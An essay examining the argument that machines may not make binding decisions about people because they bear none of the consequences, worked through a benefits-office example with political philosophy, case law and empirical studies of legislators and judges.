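# The objection that machines should not govern people because they bear none of the consequences

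## What the objection says and what to ask of it

Algorithmic governance is the use of computer systems to make, apply or enforce rules that bind people. Public bodies already use such systems to pick out likely tax evaders and to advise judges on which defendants to hold before trial. Most criticism of the practice concerns mistakes, bias and secrecy. Some philosophers and lawyers raise a different objection, which better software would not resolve. They argue that a machine has no right to decide for people at all, because it does not live with the results of its decisions.

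A benefits office pays an allowance to people who are too ill or injured to work. The legislature decides who qualifies. A caseworker reads each claim with its medical evidence, grants or refuses it, and signs the letter. Caseworkers earn the same salary whatever they decide, and they may not handle a relative's claim. Any of them could fall ill and have to apply. A claimant who is refused can appeal to a tribunal, which can call the caseworker to explain the decision.

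The director now plans to give the first decision to a system that a private firm built from the office's old files. The system would read the claim and the evidence and grant or refuse the allowance, and its decision would stand unless the claimant challenged it. If the claimant did, a caseworker would review the file from scratch and could change the decision. Claimants could still appeal to the tribunal. In a trial on old claims, the system made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers had. The statute lets the director decide claims through the office's staff, and its drafters never considered a machine. The firm proposed the system's settings, including how much medical evidence is enough, and the office approved them. Nobody asked the claimants, who can't get the allowance from any other office.

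### The argument in four lines

Call the person, body or system whose output settles a matter the decider, and call the moral right to take binding decisions for others legitimacy. The objection then runs:

1. Binding decisions about people need a legitimate decider.
2. A legitimate decider must bear the consequences of its decisions, or at least be able to bear them.
3. A machine cannot bear them.
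4. So a machine's binding decisions are illegitimate.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The demand for a legitimate decider rests on what power does to the people under it. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, gives three grounds for suspicion when one party has power over others: the others risk wrongful interference, stand below that party in a hierarchy, and do not jointly run their shared affairs. A refusal from the benefits office can leave someone unable to pay the rent, so the office needs legitimacy as well as the ability to refuse. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* raises the challenge that standards of legitimacy devised for human rulers may not fit algorithms. Even so, the director would remain answerable, since a human being chose to put the system in charge.

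The premise about machines is true of the system in the example. The system will never be ill or need the allowance, and it loses nothing when it wrongly refuses someone.

The objection therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which is also the vaguest. A stake is anything the decider stands to gain, lose or suffer from a decision, and people can have different kinds of stake. A caseworker whose brother has applied has an interest in the case, meaning a stake in how that claim comes out, so the office's rules bar her from deciding it. She also has exposure to the rule, meaning that the rule for deciding such claims may one day be applied to her. An objector who wants deciders to "bear the consequences" must say which kind of stake they mean, because the office forbids the first and can hardly avoid the second.

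The published versions differ on this. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, ask for role-reversibility, meaning that the decider and the person judged could have been in each other's place. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), holds that someone must take up the weight of a grave decision, and that a machine cannot do so, partly because it does not share human vulnerability. She concludes, more narrowly than line 4, that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and she bases this right on the dignity of the person judged. The four lines state the strongest form of the objection, and many of its supporters need only a weaker one.

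### Why a more accurate machine does not answer it

The objection's premises don't mention error rates, so the director contradicts none of them by reporting that the system makes fewer mistakes than the staff, however large the difference. Supporters of the objection intend this. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, say that their reason for keeping certain judgments human would hold even if machines became superior "in every utilitarian sense". Susienka likewise thinks the injury to dignity would remain even if human experts agreed that the machine had decided correctly.

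This reflects a more general idea, that deciding well does not give anyone the right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, illustrate it with a friend who spends on impulse and invests badly. Even if you care about her, would manage her money better than she does, and would go about it properly, you have no right to manage it. Lazar gives a public example, the Oversight Board that Facebook created to review its decisions about users' posts. He finds the Board's rulings often reasonable and its procedure impeccable, but argues that it lacks authority to govern because it owes its position to the company's unilateral decision.

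These examples establish less than the objection requires. The friend has a prior right over her own money, but no benefits claimant has a right to rule on her own claim, so an outsider must decide it and the only question is which one. The Oversight Board is a closer match, but Lazar's complaint is that the people subject to it have not authorised it, and this complaint would still apply if its members had more to lose. Both cases support the claim that competence is not enough, but they do not show that a stake is what is missing, so the second premise needs a separate argument.

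Some theorists would reject that premise because they tie legitimacy to results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out the best-known theory of this kind, Joseph Raz's "service conception", which holds that an authority is justified if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. A defender of the benefits office could extend this idea and argue that whichever decider applies the statute more reliably has the better claim to decide. The person wrongly refused the allowance has a strong interest in reliable decisions, and she may see no benefit in the fact that the caseworker who made the mistake could have fallen ill too.

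Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), thinks results alone cannot justify a decision procedure. If they could, officials could justify cruelty to witnesses whenever it produced more accurate verdicts. He is also unpersuaded by purely procedural theories, since under them a process that plainly leads to bad outcomes could be justified so long as it treated everyone with respect. He prefers a mixed view that weighs both. On such a view, a machine's lack of a stake might count against it without ruling it out, and the "must" in the second premise would weaken to something like "had better".

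Even if line 4 is true, it does not follow that the office must switch the system off. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, where the regime had no right to rule but preventing murder was reason enough for it to enforce the law against murder. The director could concede the objection and argue that wrongful refusals do so much harm that the office should use the system anyway. Lazar allows the objection to be overridden in this way mainly in emergencies, and adds that overriding it is unnecessary wherever someone could resolve the complaint without undue burden. An office that does routine work and already has trained caseworkers is unlikely to count as an emergency.

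### Legitimacy, accuracy, fairness and legality

Lazar separates three questions about any exercise of power: what it is for, how it is exercised, and who exercises it. Stone and Mittelstadt use the division to sort the standards that people apply to automated decisions. Accuracy and fairness concern the how. Legitimacy concerns the who. (Lazar himself calls the right to govern "authority" and keeps "legitimacy" for proper procedure, but he notes that most political philosophers use the words the other way.)

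A decision on a claim is accurate if it matches the claimant's actual condition and the statute's test. The office is fair if it treats like claims alike and does not let its mistakes fall mainly on one group. Neither accuracy nor fairness gives anyone the right to decide. If a retired caseworker wrote flawless, even-handed decisions at home, they would bind nobody. When a serving caseworker gets a claim wrong, the tribunal corrects her without questioning her right to decide it. Political philosophers make a similar distinction about states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, because legitimacy is a lower standard than justice.

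Lawyers may well conclude that the statute makes the director's plan legal. That would help her case but not settle it, since apartheid officials also had statutes behind them. Lazar accepts that one body can get its authority from another, provided that the other has authority to give. The statute therefore gives the director moral support only to the extent that the legislature had the right to pass it.

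The word is also commonly used in the sociologists' sense, which Abiri (2026) adopts in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*: a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. Anyone who wants to predict whether claimants will cooperate or revolt needs that concept, but someone judging the proposal can't use it to determine whether the belief is true. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that Volkswagen and Enron were thought upstanding until their misconduct came to light. They expect the public to be misled more easily about automated systems than about most institutions, because firms often keep the systems secret and people stop questioning what they deal with every day. A survey showing that claimants were content would be evidence about the office's reputation. From here on, legitimacy means the moral right.

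### Making a rule, applying it and advising on it

The objection concerns binding decisions, so whether it applies depends on what the system does. Lazar describes governing as settling on norms, putting them into practice and enforcing them. At the benefits office, the legislature makes the rule on who qualifies, and the system would apply it. If the office had kept the caseworkers and given them a computer-generated recommendation on each file, the system would only advise, and the objection as worded would not apply.

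Neither boundary is secure. Someone has to decide how much medical evidence the system requires, and a strict setting turns away more people who are truly ill, while a lax one pays more people who are not. The statute doesn't specify the amount, so whoever chooses it has made a rule. Stone and Mittelstadt find the same kind of choice in software that predicts reoffending. Its designer has to weigh detaining people who would not have reoffended against releasing people who will, and reasonable people disagree about the right balance. At the benefits office, a firm proposed the figure and officials approved it, perhaps thinking it was a technical detail.

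A system that is meant only to advise can also end up deciding. COMPAS, a commercial program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, leaves the ruling to the judge. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that it still moved some of the state's power over detention to the firm that built it. According to Susienka, people have often used COMPAS as a stand-alone tool, although nobody intended it as one. Danaher borrows terms from the debate on military drones to describe degrees of human involvement. A person is "in the loop" if the machine acts only on her command, "on the loop" if it acts by itself but she can override it, and "out of the loop" if it acts by itself and she cannot override it. The benefits office proposes something close to "on the loop", except that a caseworker reviews a case only when the claimant complains. The system therefore decides the case of everyone who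 does not complain.

The director might reply that she makes the decisions and the software is her instrument, like a calculator. If that were right, the objection would not apply, because she could fall ill like anyone else. But Lazar proposes that a system itself exercises power when it materially affects people's prospects in ways that those who design or deploy it cannot foresee and control. A calculator doesn't meet that test, but a system that has learned from thousands of old files which claims to refuse may well do so.

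### Three complaints that people run together

People who dislike the director's plan will probably say that a machine has nothing to lose, that nobody will answer for its refusals, and that nobody asked the claimants. These complaints are separate, and some small cases show that any one of them can be true when the other two are false.

Suppose the members of a housing cooperative study a program for allocating parking spaces and vote to adopt it. Their manager must explain any allocation at the next meeting, and the members can reverse it and dismiss her. The people affected have had a say and can hold someone accountable, but the program still has no stake in who parks where.

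The farmers in a village agree unanimously to settle a water dispute through a panel drawn by lot from among themselves. The panel votes in secret, gives no reasons and disbands. All the farmers had a part in setting up the panel, and its members will live with the result because they water their fields from the same canal. But the members have no accountability, that is, no duty to explain the decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

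Suppose the capital appoints a town's governor. He rations water for everyone, including his own household, and he must defend the order before a court that can overturn it and fine him. He has a stake in the order and answers for what he does, but the residents did not choose him and had no say in the order.

Much writing on automated decisions concerns the second complaint, called the responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. Susienka distinguishes her own complaint from this gap, which opens when something goes wrong. The failure she describes is present even when the decision is right and everyone knows whom to blame for errors. Danaher's worry about algocracy, rule in which algorithms structure public decisions and limit people's part in them, belongs with the third complaint. Only the complaint about the stake is the objection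 in the four lines above. The others may be better reasons to stop the director's plan, but they are different arguments, and the director can meet them without giving the machine anything to lose.

### What to ask of a proposal

A reader who has to judge a plan like the director's can put these questions to it, in this order.

1. What reason for a stake is in play? Some people want deciders to have something at risk because it makes them careful. Others want to stop officials from imposing what they would never accept themselves, or think that a person should face an equal who could have stood in her place, or believe that somebody ought to feel what a refusal does. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that role-reversibility serves further ends which machine judges might reach by another route. Nobody can test that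 reply until the objector has named the end.

2. Does the human decider whom the system would replace meet that reason? The caseworker has no money riding on a claim, by design. If the objector wants an interest in the case, she fails along with the machine, and the objection condemns the office as it already stands. If the objector wants exposure to the rule, she passes and the machine does not.

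3. Who answers for the decisions? The office should be able to name the person who would appear before the tribunal. It should also show that she could explain why the system refused a claim, and that something would follow if she could not.

4. Who authorised the system, and was the power theirs to hand on? The director holds hers from a statute that speaks of staff. The setting for medical evidence came from a firm to which the legislature gave nothing.

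5. Who consented, and could they have said no? A claimant who needs the allowance has nowhere else to apply, so her signature on the form is weak evidence of agreement.

6. What would repair the fault? The remedy has to fit the answers already given. An officer with the duty to explain refusals and the power to reverse them would help if the trouble lies in the third answer, and a fresh vote in the legislature if it lies in the fourth. Neither gives the system a stake. If the reason named at the start is a good one, if the caseworkers meet it, and if no arrangement around the machine can serve it, the office has to leave the decision with the caseworkers.

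## When human deciders must share the results, and when they must not

The demand that rulers share the results of their decisions began long before computers, as advice on how to set up a legislature. In *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke expected people who both make and enforce the laws to exempt themselves, shape the law to their own advantage, and so end up with interests apart from everyone else's. In section 143 he recommends an assembly whose members meet to pass laws and then go home to live under them, which he thought would give them a strong reason to legislate for the public good. He was more afraid of permanent assemblies and absolute monarchs, who never go back to being ordinary subjects.

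The argument reappeared a century later, in the debate over the proposed American constitution. Critics expected the House of Representatives to fill with men who would sacrifice the many to the few. *Federalist No. 57* (1788), which historians have variously attributed to James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, answered with five restraints on the members. For example, members would soon have to face the voters again, and any law they made would have its "full operation on themselves and their friends". Legislatures sometimes escape this last restraint. Congress exempted itself from several laws on employment and workplace safety until 1995, when it passed a statute applying them to its own offices.

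Locke derives the power to make laws from the consent of the society, and the *Federalist* essay lists exposure to the rule next to elections as one safeguard among several. Neither treats exposure as the source of a right to rule. Rousseau went further and made equal application part of what a law is. An objector who tells the benefits office that a machine may not decide because it will never need the allowance is treating exposure as a condition of legitimacy rather than as a safeguard. Whether that is justified depends on what exposure does for the people under a rule.

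### Exposure as a restraint and as a teacher

Officials who will have to live under a rule have a selfish reason not to make it oppressive. This is the incentive reason for exposure. The knowledge reason is that exposure teaches people what a rule is like to live under, which they may not be able to work out from an office.

John Stuart Mill relied on the knowledge reason in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), when few British workers could vote. He complained that members of Parliament almost never looked at a question, such as a strike, as a worker would see it, though he did not accuse them of wanting to sacrifice the working classes. Better motives would not have fixed this, so he wanted workers to have their own representatives. The American philosopher John Dewey made the related point in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the person wearing a shoe knows best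 that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it.

Dewey's example supports the objection less than it seems to, because the shoemaker doesn't have to wear the shoe as long as he asks the customer where it hurts and believes the answer. The argument that deciders must share the results to understand them holds only where asking fails, either because people cannot describe what a rule does to them or because nobody with power listens.

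At the benefits office, asking has probably failed already. The system learned from old files of claims, medical evidence and decisions. These are unlikely to record what happened to people after a refusal, such as who fell behind on the rent or gave up a treatment. A healthy caseworker who has never met a refused claimant does not know this either, and she does not learn it from the fact that she could fall ill one day. The director could find out by following up refused claimants, and use what they report to revise the evidence setting. That would largely answer Mill's complaint without giving the system anything to lose.

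The two reasons can also favour different people. A retired soldier in the legislature knows what combat is like but is too old to be sent back. A 25-year-old colleague who has never served could be sent, so she has a strong incentive to be careful, but she may have little idea what she is voting for.

### How much exposure it takes to restrain an official

A small sum shows how the incentive reason works. Suppose an official earns a bonus of 10 for adopting a rule that costs each person subject to it 300. Let p be the chance that the official will be subject to it too. Her expected private gain from the rule is

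10 − 300p

which is positive whenever p is below 10/300, or 1 in 30. If her chance is 1 in 50, she expects to gain 4 and self-interest favours the rule. If it is 1 in 20, she expects to lose 5 and self-interest opposes it. In general, a bonus b and a cost c put the threshold at b/c, so a bigger bonus requires more exposure to hold it in check.

What matters is the deciders' actual chance of being affected by a law, which can be close to zero even when the law formally binds everybody. Anatole France joked in 1894 that the law in its majestic equality forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. A director with a good salary and private insurance is subject to the same sickness allowance rules as a warehouse worker, but she may be far less likely to depend on the allowance.

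The official's private calculation leaves out the number of people the rule harms. It gives the same result whether the rule binds ten people or a thousand, though a thousand people would lose 300,000 between them. Exposure makes her count only the harm to herself, so it protects others only to the extent that she resembles them. It can also turn her against good rules. Suppose a tax of 300 on each of a thousand people pays for a flood barrier that saves a town downstream 1,000,000. An official who lives on a hill and has a 1 in 20 chance of paying the tax still expects to lose 5, so she has a selfish reason to vote against it. For exposure to guide her well, she would have to share in a rule's benefits in the same proportion as its costs.

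A machine in the official's place would collect no bonus and pay no cost, so its private gain would be zero whatever the value of p. Exposure would have no temptation to restrain, so the incentive reason gives no ground for demanding that the machine itself have a stake.

But someone chose the machine's objective, and the sum applies to them. Suppose the office's contract pays the firm a bonus of 10 for the strict evidence setting, and the firm's engineers live in a country that the allowance does not cover. Their p is zero, so they keep the whole 10. The system will apply the strict setting to every claim, without malice or any interest of its own. Caseworkers, who earn no bonus, now judge how much evidence is enough. The director's plan would give that judgment to engineers who profit from the strict setting and will never be subject to it.

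This is a serious complaint, but it is about the contract. The office can pay the firm a flat fee and have officials who are eligible for the allowance choose the setting. Penalties on the deploying body would also change the incentives. If the director does neither, a critic has good reason to oppose the plan, and would have the same reason if the firm supplied human assessors on the same terms.

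### What happened when legislators had sons of draft age

The sum assumes that officials respond to their own exposure, but conscience, party or fear of the voters might drive most of their decisions instead. McGuirk, Hilger and Miller tested this on members of the US Congress in *No Kin in the Game* (2017). They collected votes on conscription from 1917 to 1974, covering both World Wars, Korea and Vietnam, and identified 140 in which one side was clearly for the draft. They then traced the families of 2,287 legislators who took part.

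The study compared legislators who had a son of draft age with legislators who had a daughter of the same age, holding constant the total numbers of sons and children. Congress was drafting only men, and which of the two a parent has is close to chance. Comparing legislators with and without children would have proved little, because the two groups might differ in many other ways. Legislators with a draft-age son were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, when average support was 58%. For comparison, belonging to the president's party raised support by about 11 points.

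The danger to any one son was small. McGuirk and colleagues estimated that a registered man had about a 1 in 500 chance of dying in battle. But in the sum above, a very small p can still matter if c is very large, and service brought other harms besides death.

These legislators' votes fit the incentive reason far better than the knowledge reason. A year after a legislator's youngest son became too old for the draft, the legislator was about 12 points more likely to support conscription than just before. Among legislators with only one son, support was almost 19 points higher when he was just over the age limit than when he was just under it, and there was no such jump for only daughters. If legislators had opposed conscription because having a son at risk taught them what war does to families, their opposition should have lasted after he passed the limit.

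The researchers had no data on sons-in-law, who probably made some parents of daughters wary of the draft too, so the main comparison may understate the effect. They also had to judge which votes favoured conscription, and set aside 92 as too ambiguous. When they instead classified votes using the positions of well-known hawks and doves, the overall results were similar. For the ambiguous votes alone, comparing different legislators showed an effect in the same direction that was not statistically significant, while comparing the same legislators over time showed a significant one. Because the draft threatened legislators' children rather than the legislators, the finding concerns "themselves and their friends" more than themselves alone.

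*No Kin in the Game* is good evidence that a personal stake changes how legislators vote, but it doesn't show that the changed votes were right. It estimates that if every legislator had had a draft-age son, 30 of the 88 votes in which a majority backed conscription would have gone the other way, including a 1970 vote that defeated an attempt to effectively end the draft. Its theory treats a son's danger as a private incentive that can pull a politician away from the public interest in either direction. During the First World War conscription was popular, and legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election. Someone who thinks America was right to fight in 1917 may see those legislators as putting their families first.

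### What judges may have learned from their daughters

The evidence for the knowledge reason is weaker and comes from a study with a similar design. *Identifying Judicial Empathy* (Glynn and Sen, 2015) covers 224 judges of the US Courts of Appeals and 990 women's rights cases from 1996 to 2002, most of them about workplace discrimination. Among judges with the same number of children, those with at least one daughter voted for the woman's side about 7 percentage points more often.

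Glynn and Sen considered several explanations. If judges wanted to protect their daughters, they should also have become tougher on rape and sexual assault, but they had not. If daughters were lobbying them, more daughters should have meant more pressure, but almost all the difference came with the first. The effect appeared among male judges and was too small to detect among the few women. Glynn and Sen therefore lean towards the explanation that a man with a daughter learns about obstacles that a woman judge has already met. They don't claim to have proved this, because judges might simply want a labour market that treats their daughters well. They also could not exclude the possibility that liberal and conservative couples follow different rules about when to stop having children. Some of the subgroups were tiny, with only 21 judges in the comparison between an only daughter and an only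 son.

If the finding is right, it is a problem for the view that people can learn only by being exposed to the consequences themselves. No man on those courts could lose a job for being pregnant, and the men learned what they did from someone close to them.

The finding itself may not be reliable. In *Revisiting a Natural Experiment*, Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues (2023) re-examined the best-known result of this type, that members of the House of Representatives with daughters voted more liberally on women's issues. They confirmed the result for the four Congresses originally studied, between 1997 and 2004, then extended the data to 20 Congresses, starting in 1981. Over the whole period, each extra daughter was associated with a shift of about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the margin of error included zero. Legislators outside the originally studied group showed no daughter effect.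 Green and colleagues suspect that natural experiments attract attention when they are striking and otherwise disappear.

They did not retest the judges, who might differ from politicians. Still, Glynn and Sen had cited the congressional result to support their own, and their data cover one set of courts for six years. The conscription study is stronger evidence because it spans four wars and follows the same legislators as their sons grow older, so a quirk of one group of legislators is less likely to explain its result.

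### The rule against judging one's own cause

Locke also makes the opposite demand in section 13 of the same book. He grants that people should not be judges in their own cases, because self-love makes them partial to themselves and their friends, and he offers government as the remedy. Madison repeats the rule in *Federalist No. 10* (1787) for the same reason, writing that a man's interest would bias his judgment and might corrupt his integrity.

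American courts have enforced the rule strictly. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried people for breaking the liquor laws. He received costs only from defendants he convicted, $12 in Tumey's case, and the village kept part of the fines. The Supreme Court threw out Tumey's conviction because the procedure would tempt the average person, whether or not it had swayed this mayor. Tumey had a right to an impartial judge even if he was guilty, so the strength of the evidence against him did not matter.

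*Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal* (2009) extended the idea beyond fees. A West Virginia jury had ordered a coal company to pay $50 million. After the verdict but before the appeal, the company's chief executive spent about $3 million to help elect a new judge to the state's highest court, more than all the judge's other supporters combined. The judge refused to stand aside and voted with a 3–2 majority to overturn the award. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that he should have withdrawn because the risk of bias was too high when one side had played so large a part in choosing who would decide its case. It did not find that he was actually biased.

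Trustees, who manage property for someone else's benefit, face an even stricter rule. In the English case of *Keech v. Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court still made him hand over the lease and the profits. The judge feared that trustees would let renewals fail if they could then take the leases themselves. Trust law thus requires a person who runs another's affairs, sometimes for decades, to have as little as possible to gain from how he does it.

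Like the objection to machines, these cases disqualify a decider no matter how accurate the decision is. But they disqualify deciders for having a stake in the result, and a machine with no money, relatives or career looks like an unusually good candidate by that standard. An advocate of the director's plan can fairly say that no benefits caseworker will ever be as free of private interest as the software.

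But the advocate must also apply these cases to the people around the software. A firm that earns more when its system refuses claims is in much the same position as the mayor in *Tumey*. *Caperton* is also relevant, because the office that pays the allowance chooses what will decide claims against it. This problem is not new, since the office already hires the caseworkers, but changing one setting is easier than persuading dozens of caseworkers to become harsher, and it may be harder for outsiders to notice. The independent tribunal is the main protection whether caseworkers or software decide the claims.

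### Where machines stand among human deciders

The two traditions are compatible because they concern different stakes. The rule against judging one's own cause forbids deciders from having an interest in the particular case, while Locke wanted to disperse the legislature so that its members would be subject to the laws they made. In *Tumey*, the Supreme Court had no objection to the mayor being bound by Ohio's liquor laws like everyone else, but it objected to the $12 he received for convicting the defendant. A decider can have either kind of stake, both or neither.

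| | Exposed to the rule | Not exposed to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **No interest in the case** | A juror with no tie to the parties; a salaried judge; a benefits caseworker; a legislator voting on a law that affects her much as it affects everyone | A foreign arbitrator; a machine considered by itself |
| **Interest in the case** | The mayor in *Tumey*; a legislator voting on a law to cancel debts that she owes | A foreign arbitrator who hopes one side will hire him again; a machine whose makers earn more when it refuses |

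Both traditions approve of a decider who is subject to the rule and has no interest in the case, and condemn one who profits from the decision and will never live under the rule. Under a contract that rewards refusals, the director's system and its makers together would be the kind of decider that both traditions condemn.

Legislators are hard to classify, because a general law affects many people, often including those who vote on it. Madison observed that a law on private debts is in effect a lawsuit between creditors and debtors, with members of both groups sitting as judges. Legislative ethics rules commonly let members vote when they stand to gain only as part of a large class. An official's exposure to a rule gradually becomes a personal interest as the rule gets narrower and the official becomes surer of being affected by it. A legislator who has a 22-year-old son and is voting on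 whether to draft men aged 21 to 28 has both an ordinary citizen's exposure and something close to a party's interest.

Judges also differ in how exposed they are to the laws they apply. A male judge is not exposed to the law on pregnancy discrimination, and a wealthy judge has little exposure to the law on eviction, but few people think this makes their rulings on those subjects invalid.

Foreign arbitrators are the hardest case for the objector. When an investor sues a state, the convention that governs many such disputes requires most of the arbitrators to come from neither the investor's country nor the state being sued, unless the two sides agree on every arbitrator. The drafters wanted people who would not have to live with the results. An arbitrator from Oslo can decide what a government owes the company that ran a city's waterworks, though she will never pay that city's water bills.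 If her award is legitimate, then a decision can be legitimate even when the person who makes it doesn't bear the consequences.

One difference between the arbitrator and the machine is that the parties agreed to arbitration, while claimants at the benefits office did not agree to their decider. But that is an objection about consent, and it would apply equally to a human decider imposed on the claimants, even one who shared the consequences. A more promising difference is that the arbitrator lives under comparable laws at home and could one day be a party to a dispute herself, whereas a machine never could. Since she will never face the rule she is applying here, the objector has to explain why it matters that she is the kind of being who could be judged. Neither the incentive reason nor the knowledge reason explains this.

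### Does the objection condemn too much?

Adults make the laws on schooling, custody and the age of criminal responsibility, although they will never be children again. Similarly, civilians send soldiers to war. In the data of McGuirk and colleagues, legislators casting a vote were almost 55 on average, and the average upper age limit for the draft was about 30. In the main set of votes, only about a quarter of those voting had a son within the draft ages. If every legitimate decider must be exposed to the rule, then most laws about children are illegitimate, along with most votes ever cast to send other people to fight. Hardly anyone who presses the objection against machines believes this, so the premise that deciders must be exposed to their own rules seems false.

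One might try to rescue the objection by widening what counts as exposure. Every adult was once a child, and many civilians have children or friends in uniform. But each of these connections provides only knowledge or only a selfish reason to take care. Having been a child teaches an adult something about childhood, perhaps decades out of date, but gives her no selfish reason to spare today's children, who will repay her generation's debts. Having a son of draft age gives a parent a selfish reason to be careful about war but doesn't teach her what combat is like. The wider definition would also let the director claim exposure, since she chose the system and could fall ill tomorrow.

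It also doesn't help much to say that the legislature is exposed as a body, because it includes parents and veterans and answers to voters who include soldiers. That is a sensible way to think about institutions, but it lets the director say that the benefits office is exposed as a body too, since it includes the caseworkers who review contested decisions.

A better reply is that exposure to the results isn't always required, but its absence always counts against a decider. On this view, an unexposed decider needs a good reason for being in charge, and the people affected need other protection. Laws about children meet that standard because small children cannot legislate, and courts can appoint someone to speak for a child whose interests are at stake. Civilian control of armies also meets it, because soldiers who set their own powers and budgets would be judges in their own cause, and they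 keep the right to vote for the civilians who command them. The foreign arbitrator meets it because each side would suspect a local of bias.

The director's plan is harder to defend. The office already employs trained people who could be affected by the rule themselves and have no personal stake in the claims they decide, so she cannot argue that nobody suitable is available. She has to rely on the trial in which the system made fewer mistakes. If the difference was trivial, or if most of the remaining mistakes were wrongful refusals that claimants are too ill to contest, the objector should win. If the system would spare thousands of sick people a wrongful refusal, the objection looks much weaker.

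This version of the objection is reasonable, and it is compatible with family law and civilian command. But it makes accuracy relevant, which the original objection was meant to prevent. How much the machine's lack of exposure matters also depends on what the office does about it. The office could meet most of the practical case for an exposed decider by paying the firm a flat fee, having people who could need the allowance choose the evidence setting, and regularly interviewing claimants after a refusal. An objector who still says that the machine may not decide, however few mistakes it makes, needs a reason for exposure other than incentives or information.

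## Whether a judge must be someone who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think the relationship between the person who judges and the person judged matters even if exposure to the consequences never makes a decider more careful or better informed. They wrote about criminal courts, but the argument applies to any office that decides people's cases.

### The argument for role-reversibility

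Brennan-Marquez and Henderson imagine a legal system in 2049 in which machine judges are better than human ones. They accept that people's ability to catch errors of interpretation a machine would miss is a good reason to keep people involved for now. But they expect this reason to weaken as the technology improves, so they look for one that would still hold in 2049.

They propose that in a democracy anyone who judges others should be vulnerable to the same process and effects. A juror who convicts a shopkeeper of fraud could herself go through the process of arrest, questioning and trial, and could go to prison as a result. At the benefits office, the process consists of filling in forms, providing medical evidence and waiting for a letter, and the effect of a refusal is living without the allowance.

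Role-reversibility comes in degrees. Two positions are more reversible when fewer contingencies, meaning facts that could have been otherwise, separate them. An accusation might be all that separates a juror from the defendant, while a defendant would need a law degree, a career and an appointment to be in the judge's place.

The last step of the argument goes from reversibility to self-rule. If the judge and the defendant could trade places, the judge can see her decision as applying limits that citizens have set for themselves, though someone else faces them this time. The defendant can likewise see the court as run by citizens together, though someone else is in charge of it today. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson contrast this with people waiting for an oracle to speak.

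Under this requirement, the decider must be exposed to the rule, and it also matters whether the affected person could have been the decider. A governor who rations his own household's water is exposed to his order, but if the capital never appoints locals, none of the residents could have given it.

The step to self-rule is the easiest to challenge. The housing cooperative that voted to let a program assign parking spaces governs itself, even though the program isn't a member. Someone who loses her space can still say that the procedure belongs to the members, who can abolish it at any time. To answer this objection, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have to hold that members must do the judging themselves as well as set up the procedure. That is more plausible for prison sentences than for parking spaces. It also conflicts with the proposal that people could set the goals and delegate applying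 them to machines.

### What Rousseau required of laws

Jean-Jacques Rousseau made a similar demand in *The Social Contract* (1762), arguing in book II, chapter 4 that law must come from all and apply to all. Each citizen then thinks of himself when he votes for everyone, and none is subject to another, because all accept the same conditions. The relation between judge and defendant is much the same in Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's account, where both regard the court as their own.

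However, Rousseau's condition applies to laws, not verdicts. He thought the general will went wrong when applied to a particular person. He argued that when the Athenian assembly honoured one man and punished another, it was acting as a magistrate and no longer as the sovereign. In the following chapter he adds that the sovereign can give others the power to condemn a criminal but cannot exercise that power itself. His principle therefore supports making everyone subject to the statute on the allowance, but it has no bearing on whether the official who applies the statute must be able to fall ill.

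Brennan-Marquez and Henderson extend the demand from making law to applying it. The best defence of this is that making and applying law often overlap, as they do in the system's evidence setting. If Rousseau's condition covers that setting, the people who will live under it should have the final say over it.

It doesn't follow that a machine could have no part in choosing the setting. In chapter 7 Rousseau writes that finding the best rules for a people would take a superior intelligence, one that saw all human passions without feeling them and whose happiness did not depend on ours. He also notes that many Greek cities had foreigners write their laws. But whoever drafts the laws has no right to enact them, which only the people can do. A follower of Rousseau might let a machine propose the evidence setting, provided that the citizens or their representatives approved it in public. (Rousseau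 himself would not have accepted representatives.)

### Why the jury is the model

A criminal jury comes close to full reversibility, in which the judge and the judged could trade places. The court picks ordinary people by lot to decide one case, and afterward they remain subject to the same criminal law. The defendant might have been called to serve as a juror, and the jurors might one day be accused of a crime.

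Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that reversibility explains some of the jury's central features and is among the best reasons to keep it, though they don't claim that the jury began for this reason. American federal law, for example, excludes serving police officers and full-time public officials from juries. This makes sense if jurors are supposed to be the defendant's fellow citizens, but it would be odd if the aim were to find the people who know most about crime.

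A draft of the article described jurors who respond to judgment "as humans, not as officials", according to Frank Pasquale's 2019 review on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend recent scholarship. The published version replaces "humans" with "citizens". If being human is what counts, any person can judge any other, but if citizenship counts, a foreign defendant in federal court faces 12 jurors whose place he could not have taken, because only citizens can serve on federal juries.

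Brennan-Marquez and Henderson attach three caveats to their claim, and each affects how far it can help a critic of the benefits office.

They regard reversibility as valuable in itself, so they think a jury trial is worth having even when a judge would have reached the same verdict. The jury still makes the legal system acknowledge what judgment does to people, and makes the trial a democratic act. The director therefore can't refute them by showing that her system and her caseworkers agree on every file.

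They also accept that other values can outweigh reversibility, so their view is weaker than the objection's second premise, which treats a stake as a requirement. If the system prevented enough wrongful refusals, they could agree that the office should use it and still regret the loss of reversibility.

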